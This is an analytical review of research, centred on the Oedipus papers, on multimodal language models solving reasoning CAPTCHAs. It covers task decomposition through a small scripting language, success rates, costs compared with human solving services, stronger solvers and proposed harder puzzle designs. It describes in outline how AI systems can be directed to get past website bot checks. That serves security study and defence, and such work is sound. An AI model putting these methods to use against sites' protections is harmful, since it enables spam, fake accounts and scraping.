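# Oedipus: a study of language models solving reasoning CAPTCHAs

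## Reasoning CAPTCHAs and how models did on them unaided

Oedipus is a system that gets general-purpose AI models to solve reasoning CAPTCHAs. A CAPTCHA is an automated test that websites use to tell people from programs, so it should be easy for people and hard for software. Visitors only had to recognise what was in a picture in older designs, but they have to make a chain of inferences about it to solve a reasoning CAPTCHA.

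Gelei Deng and Haoran Ou, who contributed equally, wrote the study with Yi Liu, Jie Zhang, Tianwei Zhang and Yang Liu. All six are researchers in Singapore, most of them at Nanyang Technological University. Deng, Ou and colleagues (2024) described the system in *OEDIPUS*, a preprint of May 2024. The same six presented an enlarged version, *Oedipus* (Deng, Ou and colleagues, 2025), at ACM CCS, a computer security conference, in October 2025. They tried more models, doubled the number of puzzles per type in their main evaluation and added a test of extra training. Both versions open with the same experiment on what models could do without help and report the same numbers, so these results are for models from 2023 and 2024 even in the 2025 paper.

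### What the tests protect, and why they kept changing

Website operators worry about automation because a program can repeat an action thousands of times. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a November 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university repeatedly, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. Free email accounts and password forms have the same weakness. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) lists much the same abuses by bots, which scrape content, open accounts and post fake reviews.

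The 2003 definition describes a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass but current computer programs cannot. Von Ahn and colleagues made the second condition precise by tying each test to a "hard AI problem", one that the people working on it agree nobody yet knows how to solve. Any program that does well on the test must be convertible into a solution to that problem. The attacker may know how the test works, apart from the random choices behind each puzzle. The test's security therefore depends on a consensus about the state of AI, and von Ahn and colleagues knew that many AI researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually. They called this a win either way, since a program that broke the test would also provide a solution to the AI problem.

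The first CAPTCHAs to be broken were the early text ones, which showed a distorted word and asked the visitor to type it. *Research on the Security of Visual Reasoning CAPTCHA* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes how programs came to match people at reading single distorted letters, designers crowded the letters together so that software could not separate them, and researchers broke that as well. By 2014 automated tools read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, according to Searles and colleagues. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021), a survey of two decades of the field, notes that harder text also shut out people. When Searles and colleagues showed several participants the same partly masked text, the participants' answers agreed only 50% of the time, or 73% ignoring capitals.

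Designers turned to photographs, with tasks such as picking out the squares that contain a given object. But computer vision was getting good at object recognition. On the image tasks of reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used service, Searles and colleagues measured human accuracy of 81% and cited a bot that reached 85% in about the same time.

CAPTCHA designers turned next to reasoning puzzles. The Chinese internet company Tencent deployed the first, which shows 10 to 20 computer-drawn solid objects and tells the user, for example, to click the cube to the left of the cone. To solve it, a program has to parse the instruction, identify the objects and work out how they relate. An attack by Tencent's own designers succeeded 4.7% of the time. GeeTest and NetEase, two other CAPTCHA vendors, released similar puzzles.

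By 2021, reasoning CAPTCHAs were no longer safe from attackers willing to collect and label puzzles in bulk. Gao and colleagues trained a neural network that solved 66.7% of GeeTest's puzzles and 77.8% of NetEase's, but it needed 4,000 training examples from each vendor. A second system, which turned the instruction into steps and then filtered the detected objects one step at a time, solved 90.8% and 86.2%. Deng and colleagues asked whether a general model could solve reasoning CAPTCHAs without such preparation.

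The puzzles also burden people, though the evidence is mixed. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025), which proposes a rival design, claims they leave users frustrated and impatient. In the user study by Searles and colleagues, a rotation puzzle from the vendor Arkose Labs took people 18 to 28 seconds on average, compared with 9 to 10 for simple distorted text, but participants rated the puzzle more enjoyable.

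### Three families of puzzle

Deng and colleagues looked for reasoning CAPTCHAs that companies were selling and left out designs that existed only in academic papers. They found five types from three vendors and sorted them into three families.

In rotation puzzles, from Arkose Labs, the visitor turns an object until it faces the right way. In one example, the visitor has to line up an animal with a pointing finger. In Bingo puzzles, from GeeTest, the visitor moves one item on a board to complete a line of identical items. GeeTest's Gobang requires five in a row, and its IconCrush requires three. One version lets the visitor swap any two items, while another allows swaps only between neighbours.

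3D logic puzzles derive directly from Tencent's. In an example from YiDun, NetEase's CAPTCHA service, the user must find the number 0 that faces the same way as a yellow letter W. In one from GeeTest, the user must find the larger object to the left of a green one.

Rotation puzzles come in a small number of variations, so an attacker could in principle collect them all and look up the answers. This would not work for 3D scenes, which combine shapes, colours, sizes and positions in far too many ways.

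### The experiment without help

Deng and colleagues took ten puzzles of each type, 50 in all, and ran each one ten times on two multimodal large language models, which take images as well as text. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini, in the versions then available to developers. The researchers translated questions in other languages into English.

The researchers prompted the models in two ways. In zero-shot prompting, a model gets the task with no worked examples. In chain-of-thought prompting, it works through the task in written intermediate steps, here over several turns of conversation. The researchers judged every response by hand, and no website checked the answers. A zero-shot answer counted as correct if it described the right procedure for solving the puzzle.

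When a model got a step wrong in the chain-of-thought runs, the researchers recorded the failure, supplied the correct result and let the model continue. This let them test whether a model could do steps three and four even if it had failed step two. It also made the scores for single steps higher than they would be in real use, where a model has to build on any earlier errors.

With chain of thought, GPT-4V understood what 90.1% of the tasks were asking and Gemini 86.2%. They solved 21.0% and 17.1%. The averages conceal very different results for different puzzles:

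| Puzzle type | GPT-4V, zero-shot | GPT-4V, chain of thought | Gemini, zero-shot | Gemini, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (Arkose Labs) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gobang (GeeTest) | 2.6% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| IconCrush (GeeTest) | 4.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 3D logic (GeeTest) | 44.0% | 55.2% | 37.2% | 50.5% |
| 3D logic (YiDun) | 34.3% | 37.3% | 25.9% | 27.8% |
| Average of the rows | 17.0% | 21.0% | 12.6% | 17.1% |

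Nearly all the success came from the 3D puzzles, and chain of thought added only a few points to the average. The zero-shot averages here are calculated from the rows. Deng and colleagues give GPT-4V's as 16.0% in their text and 16.5% in their table, and Gemini's as 12.0%, but these errors don't affect the findings. The number of trials behind the figures must also have differed from the stated one. Ten puzzles tried ten times make 100 trials per model and type, which can only produce whole percentages, yet most of the figures have decimals. Each row is best read as a result on ten puzzles, because repeating one puzzle ten times gives much less information than trying ten different puzzles.

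Deng and colleagues conclude that the models could not effectively solve reasoning CAPTCHAs without human guidance. That is fair as a comparison with people, but it understates the risk to a website, because a program can keep trying. Gao and colleagues judged their own attacks against a criterion of 1% success, and GPT-4V met that criterion unaided on every type except rotation. The success rate of *VIPER Strike*, a 2026 solver built around newer models, stays above 90% on visual reasoning puzzles.

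### Where the models went wrong

On average, GPT-4V broke a puzzle into 4.4 subtasks, or solution steps, and got 2.4 of them (54.5%) right. It solved 21.0% of the puzzles. Some gap between the two rates is inevitable when one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong.

GPT-4V completed about 80% of the steps on both GeeTest's 3D puzzles (3.3 of 4.1) and IconCrush (3.7 of 4.6), but it solved 55.2% of the 3D puzzles and only 7.9% of IconCrush. If failures had fallen on steps at random, the two solve rates should have been much closer. In IconCrush, about 0.9 steps failed per attempt and about 92% of attempts failed, so a single step probably stopped the model almost every time. GPT-4V did even worse on Rotation, where it wrote out 4.7 steps on average and completed almost none.

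Deng and colleagues then sorted all the subtasks that the models had come up with by kind, and counted how often the models got each kind right:

| Kind of subtask | Distinct subtasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the task | 6 | 91.8% |
| Searching for objects by one criterion | 12 | 80.8% |
| Searching for objects by several criteria | 6 | 25.0% |
| Identifying orientation | 2 | 32.4% |
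| Judging one condition | 8 | 78.2% |
| Judging several conditions | 3 | 22.4% |
| Others | 4 | 12.0% |

The models could find all the cylinders in a scene, but when asked for the red cylinder, they might give the wrong location or point to something that was not a cylinder. Their accuracy in judging whether a statement was true also fell, from 78.2% with one condition to 22.4% with several.

The design of Oedipus is based on these numbers. A search by two criteria can be split into two searches by one criterion each, such as finding the cylinders and then finding the red one among them. If each search succeeds 80.8% of the time and the two are independent, both succeed about 65% of the time (0.808 × 0.808), far above the 25.0% for a single search by both criteria. Oedipus enforces this split with a small formal language that allows only the simpler kind of search. The 65% estimate is optimistic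 because the 80.8% comes from runs in which people had corrected the earlier steps. The categories are also small, and the figure for judging several conditions comes from only three distinct subtasks. Still, the difference is more than 50 points in both searching and judging, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Working out which way an object faces is already a single step, so it can't be made easier by splitting it into smaller ones. The models got it right 32.4% of the time. Almost no step succeeded in the rotation puzzles, so most of these successes presumably came from YiDun's letters and numbers.

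In long solutions, the models also lost track of results from earlier steps, even when they were given the whole conversation. They made more things up when one prompt contained several instructions. Deng and colleagues suggest that the models give too much weight to the most recent text, but they did not test that explanation.

### A small test of fine-tuning

In the conference version, Deng and colleagues tried to improve performance by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task, in this case solved puzzles. They used Gemini because OpenAI then offered fine-tuning only for models without image input. They collected 20 new puzzles of each type and wrote solutions to all 100 by hand. Then they trained one model on the full set and five more on sets that each left out one type, and tested all six on the original 50 puzzles.

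Fine-tuning Gemini on the full set raised its zero-shot success from 12.6% to 15.1%, and its success with chain of thought from 17.1% to 18.9%. When a model was trained on four types of puzzle and tested on the fifth, it averaged 13.2% zero-shot and 17.0% with chain of thought, almost the same as Gemini before training. Oedipus concludes that fine-tuning is impractical, because vendors keep inventing new types and each would need new examples written by hand.

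The test is too small to support much of that conclusion. It used only one version of one model, and the solutions came to 10,400 tokens in total (a token is a word or part of one), roughly 100 per puzzle. On 50 puzzles, a gain of 2.5 points is about one puzzle. The noise was at least as large. On GeeTest's 3D puzzles, the model trained without IconCrush scored 46.9% zero-shot, while the model trained on everything scored 42.0%, and there is no good reason why removing those bingo examples should help with 3D scenes. Gao and colleagues had already shown that training works on puzzles of this kind, given thousands of examples per vendor and a network built for the job. The fine-tuning test supports only the narrower claim that 100 written solutions did little for the Gemini of early 2024.

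## How Oedipus breaks a puzzle into steps, and how often it works

A search by two criteria should be much more likely to succeed if it is split into two simpler searches. But Deng and colleagues argue that models told to break a puzzle into simple steps produce inconsistent plans, which often contain the kinds of step that models do badly. They therefore had the model write its plan in a small formal language, called a domain-specific language (DSL), so that a program could check the plan before any model tried to follow it.

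### The language and its rules

A DSL script looks like SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each line performs one of four operations. *Search* finds objects that meet a condition, *reason* answers a question written in ordinary words, *locate* finds an item's position in the picture, and *operate* performs an action such as moving a piece. The lines refer to objects and their attributes, such as size, colour, type and orientation. A line can store its result under a name for later lines to use.

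Two rules keep the steps easy. A search may use only one attribute, and a reasoning step may return only true, false, unknown or an orientation. The second rule limits reasoning steps mostly to yes-or-no judgements, which the models handled well when only one condition was involved. A script must also define a name before using it.

Deng and colleagues say that the language permits only operations that models do well, but it includes orientation, which the models had failed at about two thirds of the time. Rotation puzzles can't be solved without it.

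Deng and colleagues illustrate the language with a YiDun puzzle that asks for the number 0 facing the same way as the letter W. GPT-4 wrote the script. Its first line lists every object in the picture. The next two lines search that list, one for zeros and one for the W. A reasoning step then determines which way the W faces, another search looks for a zero facing that way, and the last line returns that zero's position.

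A shorter script would search all the objects for one that is a 0 and faces the same way as the W. Deng and colleagues included that line in the example to show what the verifier, the program that checks scripts, rejects. It breaks the first rule because it joins two conditions with "and", whereas the accepted script applies them one after the other.

The example also shows that the verifier can accept a flawed script. The puzzle specifies a yellow W, but the script leaves out the colour, so it could pick the wrong letter in a picture with two Ws. Its last line uses *search* to return a position, which is what *locate* is for. Deng and colleagues say the verifier also checks that each step makes sense for the puzzle, but the only checks they describe concern the two rules and the definition of names, and a bad plan can pass those.

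### From script to answer

Before Oedipus can start, someone who knows the DSL has to write correct scripts for sample puzzles, which took the researchers up to five minutes each. A language model then learns from these samples to write its own scripts. GPT-4 could learn from examples in its prompt, while GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, a model specialised in programming, needed fine-tuning on at least 20 examples.

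The verifier checks each script and returns any errors to the model, which tries again. Once a script passes, a language model translates it into plain-language instructions. A multimodal model receives these instructions along with the picture, follows them step by step and gives an answer.

Deng and colleagues present Oedipus's lack of training and labelled data as an advantage over older solvers. Writing twenty short scripts is much less work than labelling the thousands of puzzles that Gao and colleagues needed per vendor. But the sample scripts contain a person's understanding of how to solve that type of puzzle, so Oedipus does not work out the solution from the picture and the question alone.

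Nothing checks the model's work in the final stage, so if it mistakes a cone for a cylinder in the first step, the later steps build on the mistake. Deng and colleagues considered having the model repeat steps and take a majority vote, but rejected this because of the cost. They were not aiming for a very high success rate. Four independent attempts with a 50% chance each give a 93.75% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5⁴), roughly what they expected from a person on one attempt.

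### Success rates

For the main evaluation in the conference paper, Deng and colleagues collected 100 puzzles of each of four types through the vendors' paid services and solved them by hand to get an answer key. They ran Oedipus ten times on each puzzle with each of six models. Five were commercial, and the sixth, miniGPT-4, was open-source and ran on a desktop computer.

| Model inside Oedipus | Average | Rotation | Gobang | 3D logic (GeeTest) | 3D logic (YiDun) |
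|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 73.8% | 42.8% | 93.4% | 80.7% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 35.1% | 79.1% | 82.7% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4V | 63.5% | 37.9% | 79.7% | 71.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 37.2% | 78.8% | 70.9% | 63.7% |
| Gemini | 51.2% | 31.0% | 56.3% | 59.5% | 58.0% |
| miniGPT-4 | 14.4% | 7.5% | 16.9% | 18.0% | 15.1% |

The 63.5% success rate in the paper's abstract is for GPT-4V. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored about ten percentage points higher with the same method, mostly because it did better on Gobang and YiDun's puzzles.

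Rotation puzzles stayed hard for every model. Deng and colleagues found that when models failed, they often chose an orientation close to the right one. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaAgent*, describe the rotation puzzles in the released data as a comparison of six to eight candidate images. If exactly one is correct, blind guessing would succeed 12.5% to 17% of the time. Claude's 42.8% is well above that, but the gain over guessing is smaller than the gain over the 0.0% that GPT-4V and Gemini scored unaided.

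Gao and colleagues counted 7 to 10 objects in GeeTest's pictures and 5 to 7 in NetEase's, so clicking on an object at random would work 10% to 20% of the time. MiniGPT-4's scores of 18.0% and 15.1% are not much better than guessing. The DSL can organise abilities that a model already has, but it can't make up for poor vision.

The success rates are also higher than the single-step figures imply. The script for the 0 and the W has six lines. If each line succeeded 80.8% of the time and errors were independent, the whole script would work 28% of the time. GPT-4V solved 65.0% of YiDun's puzzles, which would require a success rate of about 93% per line for scripts of that length. Perhaps the models did better with precise instructions than with steps they devised themselves. Some mistakes may also have cancelled out or made no difference. Orientation may be easier to judge in these puzzles because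 *VIPER Strike* needed only two labels, front and side, to describe how objects face in puzzles from six vendors, so even a guess has a fair chance of being right.

### Comparison with a trained solver

Deng and colleagues compared Oedipus with the stepwise solver by Gao and colleagues. Gao's code was not public, so Deng's team rebuilt the solver and trained it on 100 labelled examples. The rebuilt version solved 55.7% of GeeTest's 3D puzzles and 44.5% of YiDun's but could not attempt the other two types, which count as zero in its reported average of 25.1%.

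The comparison shows little about trained solvers in general. The original solver had solved 90.8% and 86.2%, more than any model did with Oedipus on these puzzles. The puzzles may have changed since 2021, but the rebuilt solver also had very little training data. A rebuilt version scored 85.7% and 86.4% when *VIPER Strike* tested it on a larger benchmark. Oedipus is more flexible than a trained solver and needs much less preparation, but it is less accurate on the puzzles the solver was trained for.

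*VIPER Strike* is also the best outside check on Oedipus, because it includes an independent rebuild of the whole method. The rebuild had to choose where to click, and an answer counted only if the click fell within the correct region. With GPT-4o, it solved 61.5% of 1,000 GeeTest puzzles and 66.8% of 1,000 NetEase puzzles. Deng and colleagues had reported 70.9% for GeeTest and 63.7% for NetEase with the same model. Ten human participants scored 90.7% and 95.1%. The original figures for 3D puzzles therefore seem about right, though perhaps a little high for GeeTest. No comparable check exists for rotation or Gobang puzzles.

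### How the answers were scored

Deng and colleagues scored the answers offline against their prepared answer key. Sun and colleagues say that in the released version of the test, a language model compares each written answer with the reference answer and may accept different wording for the same action. They warn that such scores are not the same as success in a browser. A description like "the 0 on the left" can be correct without giving a precise place to click, and a real website may also examine how the visitor behaves.

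The released test is much smaller than the one in the paper. It has five puzzles of each type, each run five times, so one puzzle accounts for 20 percentage points of a type's score. Deng and colleagues say they published their complete dataset, but Sun and colleagues say the full set is not available. If Sun and colleagues are right, outsiders can't rescore the main results.

Repeating each puzzle ten times adds even less information here than in the first experiment. Deng and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0, so repeated answers to the same puzzle should be nearly identical. With 100 puzzles per type, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and GPT-4V's overall average has a margin of between four and five points. Claude's ten-point lead over GPT-4V is probably real, but the gap of less than one point between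 GPT-4V and GPT-4o is too small to show a real difference. The margin is wider for rotation because the same puzzles recur with only the starting position changed.

In the 2024 preprint, Deng and colleagues tested three of these models and the rebuilt solver on 50 puzzles of each type. They doubled that number for the conference paper, but no score moved by more than 0.7 points, and GPT-4V's average stayed at 63.5%. This is hard to explain, because 50 new puzzles per type would normally shift scores like these by a few points. The paper does not comment on the close match.

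### What the verifier and the steps contribute

Deng and colleagues measured the verifier's effect by comparing full Oedipus with a version that used the model's first script, even if it had errors. They checked the scripts by hand. Without the verifier, 59.8% of the scripts were correct and the system solved 39.5% of the puzzles. With the verifier's feedback, 93.7% of the scripts were correct and the system solved 63.5% of the puzzles.

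About two thirds of correct scripts led to a solution, both without feedback (39.5 ÷ 59.8 = 66%) and with it (63.5 ÷ 93.7 = 68%), assuming that wrong scripts never did. Feedback therefore helped by producing more correct scripts, but did little to help the model carry them out. With feedback, 36.5% of puzzles still went unsolved, but only 6.3% had a wrong script, so more than four fifths of the remaining failures must have happened while the model was carrying out a correct script. Consistent with this, 85% of correct scripts for Gobang led to a solution with feedback, compared with 41% for rotation, where the model has to judge orientation.

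A second comparison tested the value of breaking the task down at all. The table gives the results for GPT-4V, with its chain-of-thought scores from the first experiment added:

| Puzzle type | No breakdown | Chain of thought, first experiment | Oedipus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.4% |
| Gobang | 2.6% | 4.5% | 80.2% |
| 3D logic (GeeTest) | 54.0% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| 3D logic (YiDun) | 34.3% | 37.3% | 65.4% |

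The gains are large, but the baseline is unreliable. Three of the four "no breakdown" figures match the zero-shot results of the first experiment to the decimal, so they probably come from the same ten puzzles per type. The exception is GPT-4V's unaided score on GeeTest's 3D puzzles, which is 44.0% in the first experiment and 54.0% here. Gemini's also rises, from 37.2% to 49.2%. The Oedipus figures are older than the main results too. Like the verifier's, they appeared in the 2024 preprint, which had 50 puzzles per type. The miniGPT-4 scores are even odder. With the same method, it solved between 7.5% and 18.0% of each type in the main evaluation but between 0.4% and 1.8% here.

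*VIPER Strike* again offers a cleaner comparison for the 3D puzzles. GPT-4o, given only the picture and the question, clicked the right place in 26.8% of GeeTest's puzzles and 16.4% of NetEase's. The rebuilt Oedipus raised these rates by 35 and 50 percentage points. Deng and colleagues found gains of only 19 and 33 points with GPT-4o, because the model's unaided scores in their tests were about twice as high. The benefit of guided steps is therefore well supported, and Deng and colleagues may have understated it for these puzzles.

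It is less clear which part of the guidance matters. Oedipus supplies both the rules of the DSL and sample scripts written by people who know how to solve the puzzles. Deng and colleagues did not test plain-language steps written by the same people, without the DSL. Much of the improvement on Gobang, where success rose from 4.5% to 80.2%, could come from a good strategy for searching the board.

### Puzzles described as new

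In *CAPTURE*, a benchmark of 61,464 CAPTCHAs from 31 vendors, Zhang and Zhou (2025) criticise earlier studies of multimodal models, including Oedipus, for covering too few kinds of CAPTCHA and too few models. The conference version of Oedipus partly answers the criticism about models by raising the number tested from three to six. It answers the criticism about kinds of CAPTCHA with a transfer test on 50 puzzles from each of two types that vendors introduced in 2023, a newer rotation puzzle from Arkose Labs and GeeTest's IconCrush.

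| Model inside Oedipus | Average | New rotation | IconCrush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 63.8% | 40.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.5% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 36.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4V | 51.3% | 35.2% | 67.4% |
| Gemini | 36.8% | 31.4% | 42.2% |
| miniGPT-4 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 6.0% |

Deng and colleagues give an average success rate of 44.1% in their introduction. That figure is left over from the preprint and averages the rates for GPT-4V and the original Gemini, but the newer models did considerably better.

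The two new puzzle types were not new enough for this test. IconCrush was one of the five types in the first experiment, and Deng and colleagues based the rules of the DSL on the errors that models made there. They say that solutions to the two new types did not guide the development of the script generator. That may be true, but they designed the DSL itself with IconCrush in mind. The other type belongs to the rotation family, which was also in the first experiment, and its scores are close to those for the older rotation puzzles.

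With GPT-4o, the rebuild in *VIPER Strike* solved between 58.4% and 73.2% of the puzzles from four vendors that Deng and colleagues had not used (Tencent, Dingxiang, Shumei and Xiaodun). All of these puzzles ask the visitor to find an object by its attributes or position, so the results show that the method works on other vendors' versions of a familiar task. Neither study tested the method on a kind of reasoning that the DSL was not built to express.

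## Whether puzzles can still keep machines out

A CAPTCHA can be useful even if machines can sometimes solve it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes its purpose as economic: the task should take a person little effort but be expensive for software, so that registering accounts or scraping pages in bulk costs money. But attackers can also pay solving services, which use human workers, software or both. Human work costs roughly 0.5 to 2 US cents per puzzle, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *COGNITION*.

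Hired people solve puzzles for 0.5 to 2 cents each, so 100,000 puzzles cost an attacker $500 to $2,000, however hard they are for machines. hCaptcha (2026), a CAPTCHA vendor, argues that puzzles are still worthwhile because they make attacks slower and more expensive. This is plausible for abuse that earns very little per action, such as spam comments, but a fake account worth a dollar stays profitable. General models weaken CAPTCHAs further only if they are cheaper, faster or easier to get than hired people.

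### Four tries at 50%

Deng and colleagues count an automated solver as equal to a hired person if it succeeds half the time and costs less than a quarter as much per attempt. The threshold is a quarter because four attempts with a 50% chance of success together roughly match a person's success rate. They credit the comparison with human labour to a 2005 paper by Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft.

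Requiring a model to cost a quarter as much per attempt as a person is too strict, because an attacker stops after the first success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the site allows k attempts, the expected number of attempts is (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) ÷ p, which Wang and colleagues use in their cost estimates. With a 50% success rate and a limit of four attempts, an attacker makes 1.875 attempts on average, so a model that costs half as much per attempt as a person would about break even.

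In another way, the argument overstates the attacker's chances. It assumes that the site allows four attempts, offers a new puzzle each time and does not flag the visitor after three failures. The new puzzle matters because Oedipus would give nearly the same wrong answer to the same picture. Wang and colleagues note that real services usually cap the number of attempts, and they assume a cap of three. With GPT-4V, Oedipus solved 37.9% of rotation puzzles, which gives a 76% chance of success in three attempts and 85% in four. A cap also works only if the site can recognise a returning visitor.

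### What a solved puzzle costs

The table averages the costs and times that Deng and colleagues report for each type of puzzle. The costs include failed attempts.

| Solver | Cost per 100 solved | Time per puzzle | Time without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oedipus with GPT-4V | $13.10 | 110 s | 68 s |
| Oedipus with GPT-4o | $6.78 | 112 s | 44 s |
| Oedipus with Gemini | $3.10 | 129 s | 59 s |
| Oedipus with Claude 3.7 | $2.40 | not given | 40 s |
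| Oedipus with Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.03 | 64 s | 21 s |
| Solving service A | $2.00 | 16 s | 12 s |
| Solving service B | $1.45 | 8 s | 5 s |

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model that was cheaper than both services on average. It cost 6 or 7 cents per hundred 3D puzzles, while the services charged 30 to 50 cents. But it cost $3.60 per hundred Gobang puzzles, while the services charged $2.00. The $3.60 figure may be a misprint, because every other model cost the most on rotation puzzles.

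The real costs may be higher. Multiplying each cost by the number of puzzles solved gives about $610 for all the commercial models in the main evaluation, but Deng and colleagues report paying model providers $1,565. They do not explain the difference, which may come from other experiments.

Oedipus also claims that solving is getting faster, from an average of 146.5 seconds with GPT-4V to 92.4 with GPT-4o and 63.6 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first two averages do not match the paper's own times for each puzzle type, which average about 110 seconds for GPT-4V and 112 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was faster than GPT-4V on Gobang and the 3D puzzles but slower on rotation, taking 318 seconds to GPT-4V's 238. Gemini 2.0 Flash was faster than both on every type, though still slower than either service.

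Much of the delay may come from the implementation rather than the method. The independent rebuild of Oedipus in *VIPER Strike* took about 3 seconds per puzzle, while people took 6 to 8.

Speed matters because puzzles expire. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned too long and kept running out of time. Even in September 2026, *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) reported that a Claude model so powerful that Anthropic restricted access to it had spent so long on an odd-one-out puzzle that the puzzle expired.

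### Stronger solvers

Oedipus needs sample solutions for each type of puzzle. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Halligan, a solver that works without them. Halligan turns the instruction into a goal and the puzzle into a set of possible answers, then searches for the one that best meets the goal. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types.

Teoh and colleagues also had Halligan work for CAPTCHA-solving services that rely on people. Over 30 days, it solved 70.6% of puzzles it had not seen before. These puzzles came from CAPTCHAs in real use, so the result is better evidence of a practical threat than Oedipus's offline scores.

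Halligan seldom failed because it misinterpreted the task. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* attributes fewer than 4% of Halligan's failures on the 2,600 puzzles to misread instructions, nearly half to choosing the wrong candidate, 27% to near misses and 21% to faulty object detection. GPT-4V had also correctly interpreted most of the puzzles it failed in the first Oedipus experiment.

VIPER, the solver in *VIPER Strike*, works around the model's poor vision by using a separate image-recognition program, trained on 800 labelled pictures, to list every object's shape, colour, orientation and position. VIPER then picks out the objects relevant to the question, and a language model chooses among them. With GPT-4o, VIPER averaged 93.2% across six vendors. The rebuilt Oedipus averaged 65.8% with the same model and scoring, on 1,000 puzzles per vendor.

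In tests with parts of VIPER removed, GPT-4o averaged 19.6% with only the picture and the question, and 69.6% when it also had the full list of objects. Adding the list therefore helped about as much as the whole Oedipus method. The rest of VIPER's gain came from selecting the relevant objects and working out their relative positions.

Ten people averaged 92.3% on puzzles from the same six vendors. VIPER scored higher than people on three of the benchmarks and lower on three, although *VIPER Strike* claims in its conference abstract that VIPER beat them on most. These vendors can no longer tell people from machines by the answer alone. They could introduce shapes that VIPER's image-recognition program wasn't trained to recognize, but an attacker could then label new pictures to retrain it, and the original training needed only about 130 per vendor.

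Newer models can do well without a special solver. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, gave eight models control of a simulated web page, where they had to solve ten families of puzzle by clicking and dragging. On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%. Distracting content around the puzzle lowered Opus's score to 79.2%.

The models' scores fell sharply when Song and colleagues counted a correct answer only if the record of clicks and drags fitted the intended way of solving the puzzle. On the eight puzzle families where this check was possible, Opus fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, GPT-5.4 from 65.8% to 26.3% and Gemini from 71.3% to 45.0%.

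Some of the detailed scores are noisy. GPT-5.4's score on a tile-restoring puzzle rose from 36.5% to 50.3% under a stricter test, which cannot make success more likely. The drops in the average scores are much too large to be noise. But the benchmark uses simplified rules in place of real websites' bot detection, and it tests general models rather than software designed to pass such checks.

### Three proposals for harder puzzles

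Deng and colleagues suggest puzzles with longer chains of reasoning, pictures that mislead models, and tasks that models cannot do at all. They tried only the first, by changing a Bingo puzzle so that it needed two moves instead of one. They found that models could not solve it, but they give no success rates.

Later results suggest that longer reasoning is a weak defence. *VIPER Strike* tested reworded questions on 100 pictures. Some versions used synonyms, some rephrased the spatial relations, and some added a step, such as finding the item that is the same colour as the cone to the left of the T. All three changes together lowered VIPER's success rate from 93.6% to 85.2% and Oedipus's from 65.8% to 45.3%. A solver with an 85% success rate still gets through within two attempts about 98% of the time. Nobody tested the new wording on people, who might also find it harder.

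Wang and colleagues found a more promising weakness when they tested seven models on 378 puzzles of 18 types. The hardest types required exact pointing or counting rather than especially long reasoning. In one puzzle, GPT-5 sensibly explained how to follow a path to its end, then clicked more than 700 pixels away. In another, it added up dice to 92 when the answer was 69.

Oedipus recommends that websites ask users to click on exact points instead of choosing tiles, add counting or simple sums, and combine several of these tasks in one puzzle. It also recommends checking that people can still solve the puzzles and changing them regularly. To test this approach, the researchers changed a puzzle about selecting animals so that models had to click on every visible eye. GPT-5's success rate fell from over 95% to 0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from over 90% to 0%.

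This is the best evidence that redesign can work, but the protection was uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 23.3% of the new puzzles, giving it a 55% chance of success in three attempts. Wang and colleagues argue that pointing at eyes comes naturally to people, but report no human scores. Models' difficulty with exact pointing may also be temporary. GPT-5 solved 10% of Wang and colleagues' puzzles that require clicking icons in order, while Claude Opus 4.6 later solved 55.5% of the icon puzzles and 96.5% of the photographic ones in Song and colleagues' test. This comparison is rough because the puzzles differ.

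The second proposal, misleading pictures, can defeat one program without stopping an attacker who has two. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a September 2026 paper about a solver that combines a fast image detector with a slower general model, whose answers are used to train the detector. The combined system solved 85.4% of puzzles across 16 classes. Small changes to the pictures could reduce the detector's accuracy to 0%, but they did not affect the general model, whose answers were then used to retrain the detector. In a simulated year in which the site changed its pictures every month, the solver recovered each time.

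Those changes targeted the detector, so the experiment does not show that general models are immune to misleading pictures. Gelei Deng and Yi Liu worked on both Oedipus and IllusionCAPTCHA, which hides its content in visual illusions. Wang and colleagues report that the best models of the time did little better than guessing on these illusions. A vendor would have to test newer models before assuming the result holds for them.

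Deng and colleagues suggest predicting what happens next in a video of a physical event as a task beyond models' abilities. They did not test this, and later models may be able to do it. GPT-4V and Gemini solved none of the rotation puzzles, but Claude 3.7 solved 42.8% of them with Oedipus.

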